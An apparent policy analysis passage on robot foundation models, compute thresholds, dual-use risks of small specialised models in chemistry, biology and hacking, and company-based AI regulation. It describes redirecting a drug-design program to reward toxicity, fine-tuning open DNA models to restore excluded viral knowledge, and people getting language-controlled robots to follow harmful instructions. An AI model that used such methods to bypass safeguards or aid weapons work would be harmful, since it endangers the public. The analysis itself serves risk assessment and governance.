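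The model receives pictures from the robot's cameras, the positions of its joints and an instruction such as "clean the kitchen". It produces a short sequence of movements, the robot carries out the first part, and the cycle repeats. In training, the model learns to imitate recorded movements, much as the game-playing model Script2Play learned to copy its scripted experts.

Movements are hard to predict because several different ones often work. A robot arm can go around a cup on the left or the right, but the average of those two paths would knock it over. The action expert therefore learns by a method called flow matching. The developer blends each recorded movement with random noise, and the network learns which way to shift the blend to recover the movement. In use, the network starts from pure noise and shifts it in small steps until it reaches a single movement.

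Physical Intelligence also trained π0.7 on failed attempts. People marked the mistakes in each recording and scored the attempt from 1 to 5 for quality, so that the model could learn from a clumsy attempt without copying it. An operator can ask the model for a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes.

NVIDIA's GR00T N1 likewise joins a small vision-language model to a movement generator. Some companies, however, have stopped building on other developers' models. Generalist (2026), another start-up, trained about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, also trained its Helix 2.5 from random weights, although the previous version had started from a ready-made vision-language model.

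Both companies pretrain on recordings of people, which are much easier to collect than recordings of robots. Generalist's *GEN-1* describes more than half a million hours of data from devices that people wore while they worked. The model then needed about an hour of robot data for each new task. A model trained this way presumably contains much less information about chemistry or programming than one built on a model related to those used in chatbots, so the dangers it poses are mostly physical.

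### How much compute do they take?

Google trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma on 4 trillion tokens, which took 6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²), or about 9.6 × 10²² FLOP. That is just under the 10²³ mark in the European Commission's test for a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's one-third test, Physical Intelligence would become the provider of a modified model if it used a third of Gemma's training compute, or 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, to modify it. For a model of 5 billion parameters, that means training on about a trillion tokens. If a second of recording takes 1,000 tokens, the company would need roughly 300,000 hours of recordings.

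The same assumption gives a rough figure for GEN-1. Half a million hours is 1.8 × 10⁹ seconds, or 1.8 × 10¹² tokens. If the model has 10 billion parameters, one pass through the data would take

6 × 10¹⁰ × (1.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

The parameter count and the token rate are both guesses, but GEN-1 would reach Europe's systemic-risk threshold only if the estimate were about ninety times too low, and California's threshold only if it were about nine hundred times too low. HumanoidMegaHub reports that Amazon has a larger model, with 62 billion parameters, running on 500 robots. Training that model on one pass through the same amount of data would take about 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP, still well below both thresholds.

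Figure is preparing for much bigger training runs. Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale commits compute worth $3.5 billion* (2026) reports that the cloud company may install up to 100,000 Nvidia chips for Figure, with the first due in the second half of 2027. Like the chips imagined for Jane Street, the full 100,000 could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. A shortage of data may not limit the company for long either. 腾讯科技 reports that Index, Figure's collection of human recordings, grows by about 35 minutes every second. At that rate, about 50,000 hours a day, Index would add as much data in ten days as GEN-1's whole data set contains.

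A Figure model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP could well be a foundation model under California law, since the company is designing it for many kinds of tasks. Its status in Europe would be less certain, because its main output would be movement rather than language or images.

### What can they do in unfamiliar places?

Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robots had practised these jobs elsewhere but had never seen the homes or the objects. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A version that had not been pretrained on human recordings succeeded 9% of the time.

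The scoring was strict. A robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying test, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure. But Figure ran the test itself and chose the three jobs. 极客公园 reported in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) that others in the industry disputed whether the model generalises at all. The comparison with 9% is good evidence that the human recordings help, but little evidence of how the robot would do at a job nobody had taught it.

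Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a test in which the company told its model, also called π0.7, to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The company had collected no demonstrations of the task, and a search of the training data found only two of its own recordings of a robot handling an air fryer, along with some from a public data set. The model did part of the job after a few false starts, and did much better when a person talked it through each step. It also folded laundry on a pair of industrial arms for which the company had no laundry data, succeeding about as often as expert human operators who were controlling those arms remotely for the first time.

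Robots are far more reliable at simple, repetitive jobs they have practised. Generalist gives these success rates:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 (November 2025) | GEN-1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

General models from frontier labs can also control robots. *WorldLeague* (2026) tested 13 systems on 60 simulated robot tasks with different physical demands. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, fully completed only 13 of the tasks. So the frontier labs may reach some robot abilities first, as they have with hacking, but nobody is close to building a machine that can do whatever physical job its owner asks.

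### Harm from mistakes and misuse

Robots killed people even before they ran on large neural networks. A researcher at NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety, counted 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017, most of them involving stationary robots. Factories usually keep such robots behind fences. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that BMW added barriers and partitions when it tested Figure's humanoid in 2025.

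A machine can misclassify an unusual situation in a public place, as a self-driving car did in San Francisco in October 2023. A car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company had to update all 950 of its cars because they shared the software.

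A humanoid robot in a home would have no fence around it, and it can't stop as safely as a factory arm because a two-legged machine that loses power falls over, perhaps onto a child. A robot that is 99% reliable and does 200 jobs a day will fail about twice a day, though most failures will be trivial. Generalist says that its model improvises, for example by reaching for falling objects, and that this can be a liability as well as a strength. Few homes have a humanoid yet, so whether they will hurt many people there is still conjecture. HumanoidMegaHub cites an estimate of just over 38,000 humanoids shipped so far in 2026, with theme parks, shops and other public venues accounting for most of the recent growth.

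People could also misuse robots deliberately. Researchers have shown that people can sometimes get language-controlled robots to carry out harmful instructions the robots should refuse.

### From navigation to weapons

Skydio, an American company, first sold a consumer drone that could follow a cyclist through a wood while avoiding the trees. It later supplied reconnaissance drones to the US Army and left the consumer market in 2023. The ability to navigate without a pilot was useful to both consumers and the Army. In Ukraine, both sides use modified consumer drones. Some attack drones there can lock onto a target that an operator has picked and steer themselves for the last stretch if jamming cuts the radio link.

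These cases are good evidence that navigation and tracking carry over to weapons. Neither needs a large model. A model running on a small chip on the drone can find a person or vehicle in a camera image, and it would fall below any compute threshold.

It is much less clear that general robot models add to the danger. A model that folds towels would be a worse weapon than a cheap drone. An army might have more use for a robot that can walk over rubble, open doors and handle unfamiliar objects, but for now it is conjecture that a household model would give an attacker these abilities. Success rates like Figure's 56% suggest that such a model would often fail.

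In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and China's Unitree, pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. In May 2024 Chinese soldiers at an exercise in Cambodia displayed a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked much like Unitree's. Unitree said it didn't sell to the military, which may be true, since a manufacturer can't easily control what happens to a robot after the first sale. Agility's humanoid is now due to be tested in aircraft inspections at a US Air Force base, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. That is a military use, but it doesn't break the pledge not to arm robots.

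### Could a robot replace laboratory skill?

Dangerous experiments in biology and chemistry take practical skill as well as knowledge. In mid-2025, researchers ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on virology work. About 5% of those with access to chatbots completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. Chatbots have improved since, but the result suggests that novices need more than good written advice. A robot that could handle the materials might make up for their lack of practical skill.

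AI systems already run experiments in automated laboratories. In 2023 chemists at Carnegie Mellon University described a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that took a request in plain English, planned some well-known reactions and ran them on laboratory robots. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to design more than 36,000 small protein-making reactions, which Ginkgo's automated laboratory carried out. Both projects used specialised equipment that experts had set up and were supervising.

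Nobody has publicly shown that a novice with a robot can do a dangerous procedure that the novice couldn't do alone. Long procedures are hard for unreliable machines. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability p, it completes n steps without a failure with probability pⁿ. For 50 steps, that is about 61% when p is 0.99 and 8% when p is 0.95. A robot that can detect a failed step and retry it has a better chance of finishing.

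Teaching the robot the task is another obstacle. GEN-1 needs about an hour of robot data for a new job, and someone who already has the skill would probably have to help produce that data. But an expert would have to do this only once, because every copy of the trained model would then have the skill. If the company published the weights, it couldn't withdraw the skill afterwards. Copying an expert's skill in this way is the most plausible way for a robotics company to make dangerous experiments easier, but this remains conjecture.

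### What existing rules check

In the European Union, a manufacturer must assess a machine's hazards before selling it, including hazards from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A new Machinery Regulation, which replaces the current directive in January 2027, requires an outside body to check certain machine-learning systems that perform safety functions, such as stopping a robot arm when a person comes near. It doesn't require this check for a model that only plans the arm's ordinary movements. The United States has no general approval process for robots, but regulators can act against unsafe workplaces and order recalls of dangerous consumer products.

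Machinery law is designed to protect the people around the machine. An inspector might ask whether a laboratory robot could crush a technician's fingers, but the law gives no reason to ask which pathogens it could handle. Foreseeable misuse under that law does not normally include someone fitting a rifle to a robot.

Software updates are a further difficulty because the new EU regulation usually wouldn't require a new assessment after an update the manufacturer had planned for, even if it taught the robot many new tasks. Someone who changes a machine's software in a way the manufacturer hadn't planned, and so creates a new hazard, may have to assess the machine again as if they had made it.

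Vehicle rules deal with updates better. European authorities approve each type of car before it goes on sale, and manufacturers must have a process for checking whether each software update affects that approval. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but the federal regulator can order a recall. Tesla has said that its cars and its Optimus humanoid share much of their AI, but vehicle regulators in either place have no say over what the shared AI does in a humanoid.

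Moving a model to another machine is becoming routine. Since October, Physical Intelligence has let customers upload data, fine-tune its models and use them on their own robots. The models run in the cloud, so the company could in principle notice a suspicious customer. It cannot monitor copies of its older π0.5 in the same way, because that model's weights are public. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the company Multiverse Computing has shrunk π0.5 by 60% to fit on a small computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. A robot can carry a computer of that size and run the model without connecting to Physical Intelligence.

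Export controls cover military equipment and some civilian machines. The international list of dual-use goods includes robots designed for explosive environments, intense radiation or altitudes above 30,000 metres, but not ordinary humanoids. Governments can also block sales to particular military buyers. These controls work best on physical goods that pass through customs and do little to restrict model weights that anyone can download. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but it dropped the rule that May. The rule exempted open-weight models, and today's robot models would have fallen far below its compute threshold.

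Governments are also discussing weapons that choose and attack targets with little or no human control. At a UN conference in November 2026, 128 states agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument (The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026)). About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and the agreement does not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding (The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026)). Even a binding treaty might not cover a civilian company that trained a weapon's navigation model.

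## Can small specialised models be dangerous without a large training run?

Target-tracking software for a drone can be small because it does one thing. Chemistry, biology and computer security also involve narrow tasks, some of them hazardous. In 2022 a company with a few rooms at a university showed that one of these hazardous tasks takes little computing.

### The toxicity experiment

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, in Raleigh, North Carolina, writes drug-discovery software and looks for treatments for rare diseases. Its chief executive reported in *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security* (Ekins, 2024) that the company had about 2,000 square feet of laboratories and 2,700 of offices, and had received roughly $21 million in grants since 2016.

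One of the company's programs proposes new molecules and scores each on its predicted properties. It normally gives lower scores to molecules it predicts will be toxic. In 2021 the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons invited the company to a conference on the misuse of new technology. To prepare, Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed the program to reward predicted toxicity instead. Running on one of the company's own servers, it proposed about 40,000 candidate molecules in under six hours. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical-warfare agents, and new molecules that the program predicted to be even more toxic.

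The work looked much like the company's usual work, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Some Alzheimer's drugs act on the same enzyme as nerve agents, so a company can have good reasons to study that enzyme.

The computing was trivial. If the server had contained one chip as fast as those assumed earlier for the trading firm XTX, running at full speed, six hours would come to

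10¹⁵ × 21,600 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

less than a four-hundred-thousandth of Europe's systemic-risk threshold. That leaves out the earlier training of the program's models, but a company of this size could not have afforded a training run anywhere near the threshold.

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a program and how many candidates it then produces, but did not show that the candidates are toxic. Toxicity predictions are also least reliable for molecules unlike those in a model's training data, such as the new molecules that caused the alarm.

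An attacker would still have to obtain the ingredients, make the substance without being poisoned, and spread it. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and its own production plant when it released sarin, a nerve agent known since the 1930s, on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed 13 people on trains that carried thousands. The sect's difficulties were in producing and delivering an agent that was already known.

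von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, made a similar objection within weeks of the paper. He called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and remarked that the world already had enough such agents. For an amateur that seems right, because a list of new molecules solves a problem that an amateur doesn't have. A new agent would matter more to a government or a well-equipped group that could already make the old ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that chemical attacks have become more likely, but good evidence that a tiny outside developer can turn a useful model into a hazardous one in an afternoon.

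### Models of DNA and proteins

Biological design models are much larger than the toxicity program. Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute in California released in February 2025, treats DNA as a language model treats text and learns to predict the next letter. *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025) gives the size of its data set as 8.8 trillion tokens, one for each letter of DNA, from all domains of life. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, so one pass through the data would take

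6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (8.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about a fifth of Europe's systemic-risk threshold. A researcher can use Evo 2 to judge whether a mutation is likely to do harm, because harmful changes tend to produce sequences that the model finds improbable. It can also write new DNA.

EvolutionaryScale, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers, released the protein model ESM3 in 2024. The developers hid parts of the sequences, three-dimensional shapes and functions of billions of proteins and trained the model to fill the gaps. The largest version has 98 billion parameters and took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. In one test it designed a fluorescent protein whose sequence was only 58% identical to that of the nearest known fluorescent protein.

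Both developers took precautions with the training data. The Evo 2 team left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, so the data contained no viruses that infect people. EvolutionaryScale removed viruses and officially listed toxins from the data for the small version whose weights it published, and kept the largest version on its own servers.

For a little over a year, the United States had a separate reporting threshold for biological models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The lower threshold made sense because all of the training for a model like Evo 2 is on biology, while most of a chatbot's is on other subjects. ESM3 exceeded the lower threshold about tenfold and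 Evo 2 about twentyfold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Evo 2 came out. The EU's AI Act, the state laws and the proposed FRONTIER Act contain no separate threshold for biological models.

Even the lower limit would not have covered Evo 1, the predecessor of Evo 2. Evo 1 has 7 billion parameters and a data set of 300 billion tokens, which implies about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, an eighth of the limit. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, modelled on a well-known natural virus. They built about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. Such viruses don't infect people and may one day treat infections that antibiotics can't. The result still matters here because a committee of the US National Academies had concluded in March 2025 that existing tools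 couldn't design a new virus.

The 10²³ threshold was reasonable for finding the largest biological models but would have been poor at identifying the hazardous ones. It would not have covered the toxicity program at any size, because that program worked on small molecules rather than sequences.

### How well do the precautions hold?

Evo 2's weights are public, so its safety depends on whether users can recover knowledge of the viruses left out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version, measuring how well it handled viral sequences, predicted the effects of mutations, and predicted how severe a virus would be, before and after further training. It found that further training could quickly restore some of the lost capability, and that the original model already contained some relevant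 information despite the exclusion.

*Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) mentions one study that used carefully chosen prompts to steer DNA models towards pathogen-related outputs, and another that tested whether excluding dangerous training data holds up against deliberate retraining. Excluding the data probably stops careless misuse, but it doesn't reliably stop a skilled person who can collect the data elsewhere.

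It is less clear what such a person would gain. *ViroBench* (2026) tested how well DNA models could continue the protein-coding parts of viral genomes. On the shortest sequences, the largest Evo 2 model had a match score of 27.3%, while random guessing would score about 25% because DNA has four letters. This is only slightly reassuring, because many different sequences can do the same biological job, so a continuation can differ from the natural one and still work. The test also used the models without any extra viral training.

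To use a design, somebody also has to make the DNA. Companies that sell DNA to order can screen requests. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) found that two of four screening programs reliably caught AI-redesigned versions of hazardous proteins, even in short fragments.

Until recently, biological design models also required expertise. A novice would not know what to do with a string of DNA letters, so these models mainly extended what trained scientists could do, and the worry about novices concerned chatbots. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, raised that worry after Anthropic announced that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic training create biological weapons. Adler, who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, expected other developers to match the model within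 months, and said one might already have done so and be using its model in secret. He acknowledged that obtaining laboratory materials might be a bigger obstacle than know-how.

General models can now operate the specialised ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and at running protein-design work from start to finish. The testers used the model with OpenAI's biological-risk filters switched off, so ordinary users would have been more restricted. But someone running an open-weight general model has no such filters to get past. A rule that applies to each model separately would not cover the combination if both models were below its threshold.

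### Small teams that find security flaws

In computer security, a small company can build a powerful system without training a model. It can take another developer's language model and add software that selects the model's input, runs its suggestions and discards those that fail.

The largest public test of such systems was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. In August 2025, seven finalists of the 42 teams that entered ran their systems for about 143 hours with no human help. A system earned points for an input that triggered a flaw, and more for a patch that fixed it.

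Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% and patched 25%. Each successful task cost about $152 on average. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted, 18 by DARPA's count and 25 according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the competition by organisers, competitors and others.

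The winning team combined Samsung Research with three universities, but the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), is a New York security firm that DARPA describes as a small business. It won $3 million. The firm deliberately avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it expected a mid-priced model to be good enough if people broke the problem into small enough pieces. More recently, the security start-up AISLE used its AI system to find all 12 of the flaws that OpenSSL's maintainers fixed in January 2026. OpenSSL encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and experts had been searching its code for many years.

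### How much of the ability came from the frontier model?

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the contributions. They first ran an ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of slightly altered inputs until something crashes. Fuzzing is decades old and needs no AI, and it found 34 of the competition's 63 flaws by itself.

The teams found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. Some could be triggered only by inputs that random changes almost never produce, such as a correctly formatted spreadsheet containing particular text. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this difference to language models, because few teams had improved their fuzzing in other ways. One team added only language models to standard fuzzing and found several of the 22.

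In the patching test, Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, was given an input that triggered each of the 63 flaws. It had no special security tools and ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, already an old model by then, but it correctly fixed 33 of them for about $120 in total. The teams' systems fixed 16 flaws that neither Claude Code nor a second simple agent could fix, so the added software helped.

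Almost all the teams relied on commercial models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $50,000 of credit to every finalist. Two teams fine-tuned open models, but only one used its fine-tuned model in the final. The small teams' own contribution was mostly engineering, much of it to keep their systems running. The winner gained its lead largely because its rivals' systems stopped working partway through. Zhang and colleagues think a system that reliably applied only the basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

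So the understanding of code came mainly from the frontier labs, and the outside developers turned it into a tool that could work alone for six days. This is partly reassuring, because a lab that hosts its model can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, or withhold its strongest model. Withholding the strongest model now matters a lot. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and rates Astra's hacking ability "Critical", the highest level in the company's safety framework.

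The reassurance no longer holds if the underlying model has open weights, since a small firm can then also post-train it for the task. The law barely applies whether or not the weights are open, because a company that only builds software around a model uses no training compute.

### Do general models make the specialists redundant?

If the leading general models caught up with the biology models, the argument that frontier labs reach each dangerous capability first would apply to specialised models too.

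In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* offered evidence that general models are catching up with specialised ones. It showed that OpenAI's general models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. The main laboratory test was of binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target and are useful as starting points for drugs. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, and 35 of 322 designs bound their targets, with at least one success for each of five targets (凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026)). In another test, GPT-6 rewrote the parts of six small antibodies that grip the target, and 128 of 182 new versions bound.

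The first result does not show a match with specialised models, because they filled in the binders' amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to send to the laboratory. The success rate was also lower than those reported for specialised models. RFdiffusion, released in 2023, had a 19% success rate in its original paper, and *Latent-X* (2025) and The Context's *Biohub's Protein World Model* (2026) report higher rates for newer specialised models.

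Anthropic had Claude run specialised models. Two Claude models researched each target, installed open-source protein-design programs, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target after one or two days, without human input into the design decisions. Adaptyv Bio, which tested designs for Anthropic, found that Claude's success rate was higher than those in the design competitions it had held for human experts.

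| System | Type | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (2026) | General, with specialists for sequences and selection | 10.9% |
| RFdiffusion (2023) | Specialised | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | General models running specialised ones | 27% |
| Latent-X (2025) | Specialised | 10–64%, depending on target |
| Biohub's model (2026) | Specialised | 36–88%, depending on target |

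The rows aren't strictly comparable, because some targets are much easier than others and, as OpenAI points out, the rate depends on how strictly a team filters its designs beforehand and what it counts as binding. On a computer-scored test of protein shapes, an unreleased OpenAI model did beat RFdiffusion, by 43.7% to 27.8%, while GPT-6.2 came slightly behind it.

General models have come close to specialised ones in protein design and lead on some measures, but they haven't yet replaced them in the laboratory. Even if they caught up completely, overseeing general models alone would not be enough. A frontier lab can refuse dangerous requests to the model it hosts, but nobody can block those requests once a specialised model is on thousands of hard drives.

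### When a small model is enough

The cases where a small model did well have three things in common. The first is rich data that somebody else paid for. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that transformed the prediction of protein shapes in 2020, learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over five decades. That laboratory work took the place of the giant training run that a chatbot needs. Evo 2 similarly depends on decades of public DNA sequencing.

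The goal was also narrow enough to measure with a single score, such as predicted toxicity or whether a particular program crashes. A model doesn't need general knowledge of subjects like history or law to improve a score like that.

Cheap checking may matter most, because it lets a developer make up for a mediocre model with more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

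1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With one attempt, a 19% success rate is far better than GPT-6.2's 10.9%. With 30 attempts, the chances of at least one success are 99.8% and 97%, so the better model has little advantage. In software, the number of attempts can be enormous, because a computer can run a program thousands of times for very little money and a crash is easy to recognise. Even a method that works once in a thousand tries has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 5,000.

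Checks on a model's work are rarely fully reliable. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, human reviewers found that 38% of the Claude Code patches that passed every automatic test were wrong. Checking is even harder in biology. Joy Jiao, who leads life-sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the best experiment is a "hard-hard problem", in which good answers are difficult both to produce and to verify. Her team therefore began with a protein that glows green when the experiment works.

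The toxicity experiment had data and a narrow goal but no real check on its results. The program scored 40,000 molecules using only its own predictions, so nobody knows how many would be poisonous. An attacker would have to make them to find out, which would be slow and carry considerable personal risk. Checking predictions about a pathogen's ability to spread between people would be even harder, because data are scarce and no quick test exists.

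A small model is also a poor substitute for a large one on broad tasks. Someone planning an attack has to buy things, solve unexpected problems and avoid notice, and no single score measures all of that. General models are better at this mix of tasks, and they improve with scale. Scale helps even within a speciality. When OpenAI built GPT-4b micro, a small model for proteins, it found that performance improved predictably as the model and its training data grew.

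By these criteria, a small outside developer is most likely to build something dangerous today in hacking, where data is plentiful and checking results takes almost no effort. The developer's best route is to build on a general model's ability to work with code. Toxin and protein design come next, but the need for laboratory work slows development there. A small model that could by itself give a novice a biological weapon remains unlikely, though a general model that runs several small ones for the novice is a more serious possibility.

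## Would rules aimed at companies work better than rules aimed at models?

No plausible threshold for individual models would have picked out the drug-discovery company in Raleigh, and Xiaomi and IQuest trained strong hacking skills into models below or near Europe's threshold. One proposed remedy is entity-based regulation, in which a company's own features, such as its spending on AI, trigger legal duties that cover everything it does with AI.

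### The case against regulating single models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) sets out the argument in detail. Dean Ball is a policy researcher who joined the White House science office before the paper came out, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. The paper covers the most advanced general systems, not narrow machine learning.

Ball and Ramakrishnan start from SB 1047, a California bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. The same month, OpenAI released o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

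Regulators could try to count compute more carefully, but they would have to decide whether to include training runs that failed and had to restart. They would also have to decide how to treat a model that keeps learning after release, or a small model that matches a large one by using a design the large one invented. Two states could decide differently and disagree about whether the same model was covered, and companies could arrange their work to stay just under the threshold. Rules triggered by a model's dangerous properties would avoid the need to count compute, but they would give developers a reason not to look for those properties.

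Some risks don't come from any single model. A thief might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A strong agent that lacks knowledge of pathogens could work with a weaker model that has it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer that uses a powerful model in-house to make money on financial markets. The danger in that case depends partly on the firm's other systems and staff.

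Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with how American law treats drugs and banks, and they think an AI developer is more like a bank. Regulators approve drugs one product at a time, because a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. They supervise banks as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous.

### What would trigger the duties, and what they would be

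Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research counts only if the company is developing models on broad data with the stated or foreseeable aim that they perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least about as well as people. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer this as an illustration, and say legislators could change the amount or count only spending on computing.

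They discuss a range of duties without recommending a particular set. The lightest is disclosure, and the heaviest resembles the licensing and continuous inspection of nuclear plants. The intermediate options are a chief risk officer who reports to the board and independent auditors for risky decisions. A covered company might have to report regularly on major new capabilities in any model it was training, storing or using, so nobody would have to decide whether an updated model was a new one.

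Rules aimed at companies could help a good deal with outside developers. If miHoYo qualified because of its planned language model, the same duties would apply to its game-playing agents and coding tools, however little compute each had used. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, had already suggested covering all of a frontier firm's models, including those it never releases.

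### California's objection

Three weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper appeared, Bommasani and colleagues had advised California that generic developer-level thresholds "seem to be generally undesirable". They gave two main reasons. Small companies can build influential and possibly risky models, as DeepSeek did, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small if a regulator counts employees. Company-wide measures would also cover huge established businesses that are only experimenting with AI.

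The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the California warning is about customary measures that ignore how the AI industry works, and spending on AI research is not one of those. A supermarket chain with 100,000 employees and a small AI team would fall far below the sample law's $1 billion threshold. But the spending trigger doesn't resolve the DeepSeek example, because even if DeepSeek had spent its whole initial research budget of roughly $450 million in one year, it would have reached less than half the threshold.

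Bommasani and colleagues also ask whether outsiders can check a threshold. Accountants already audit revenue in many companies, but a company would largely decide for itself which spending on salaries and chips counted as AI research. Bommasani and colleagues warn that many companies may do nothing if left to judge whether a rule applies to them, and cite an earlier AI policy in New York that worked this way.

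### Four companies, three kinds of trigger

The table applies these ideas to Jane Street, miHoYo, Meituan and a small drug-discovery firm like the one in Raleigh. Spending appears twice because the result depends heavily on whether the law counts only research on general models.

| Company | $1 billion a year on general-model research | $1 billion a year on any AI computing | $500 million in revenue | Original Seoul list |
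|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | No, if its models only forecast prices | Yes | Yes | No |
| miHoYo | Yes, if it spends near its ceiling | Probably, on the same condition | Yes | No |
| Meituan | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Small drug-discovery firm | No | No | No | No |

Like the European and American laws, the sample law would not cover Jane Street if the firm trained only price models. If the law counted all AI computing, the firm's contract with Crusoe alone, at about $2.6 billion a year, would put it well over the threshold, and the regulator wouldn't have to know what the models were for. This is the clearest advantage of a company trigger over a model trigger.

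That depends on how the rules are drafted. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a 1992 US law on digital music recorders. The law's definition left out music stored on computer hard drives, and a court later ruled that an early MP3 player was exempt because it copied from hard drives. A rule aimed at companies could similarly miss a forecasting project that gradually became broader, if the rule's trigger counted only general-model research.

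The wider trigger would also cover some companies unnecessarily. If Jane Street's models only forecast prices, rules about biological weapons have no purpose there. The same could be true of a carmaker training driving software.

miHoYo's spending ceiling works out at about $5 billion a year, five times the trigger. Because the sample law includes planned spending, it could apply before miHoYo had trained anything large. But if miHoYo spent less than a fifth of its ceiling, it would escape.

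Meituan's general model, LongCat-2.0, probably passes Europe's systemic-risk threshold, but its pretraining run cost only about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, estimate that as much as 90% of a model's true cost comes before the final run. At 90%, LongCat would have cost about $70 million, a fourteenth of the trigger. Post-training and Meituan's other models would add to this, and its specialised chips may cost more. Even so, a spending trigger might miss the only one of the four companies known to have built such a model.

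A revenue test would cover all three large companies. miHoYo's mobile income from Genshin Impact alone was $514 million in 2024, slightly above California's $500 million threshold. But on its own, that threshold would also cover thousands of airlines, retailers and manufacturers that build no advanced AI.

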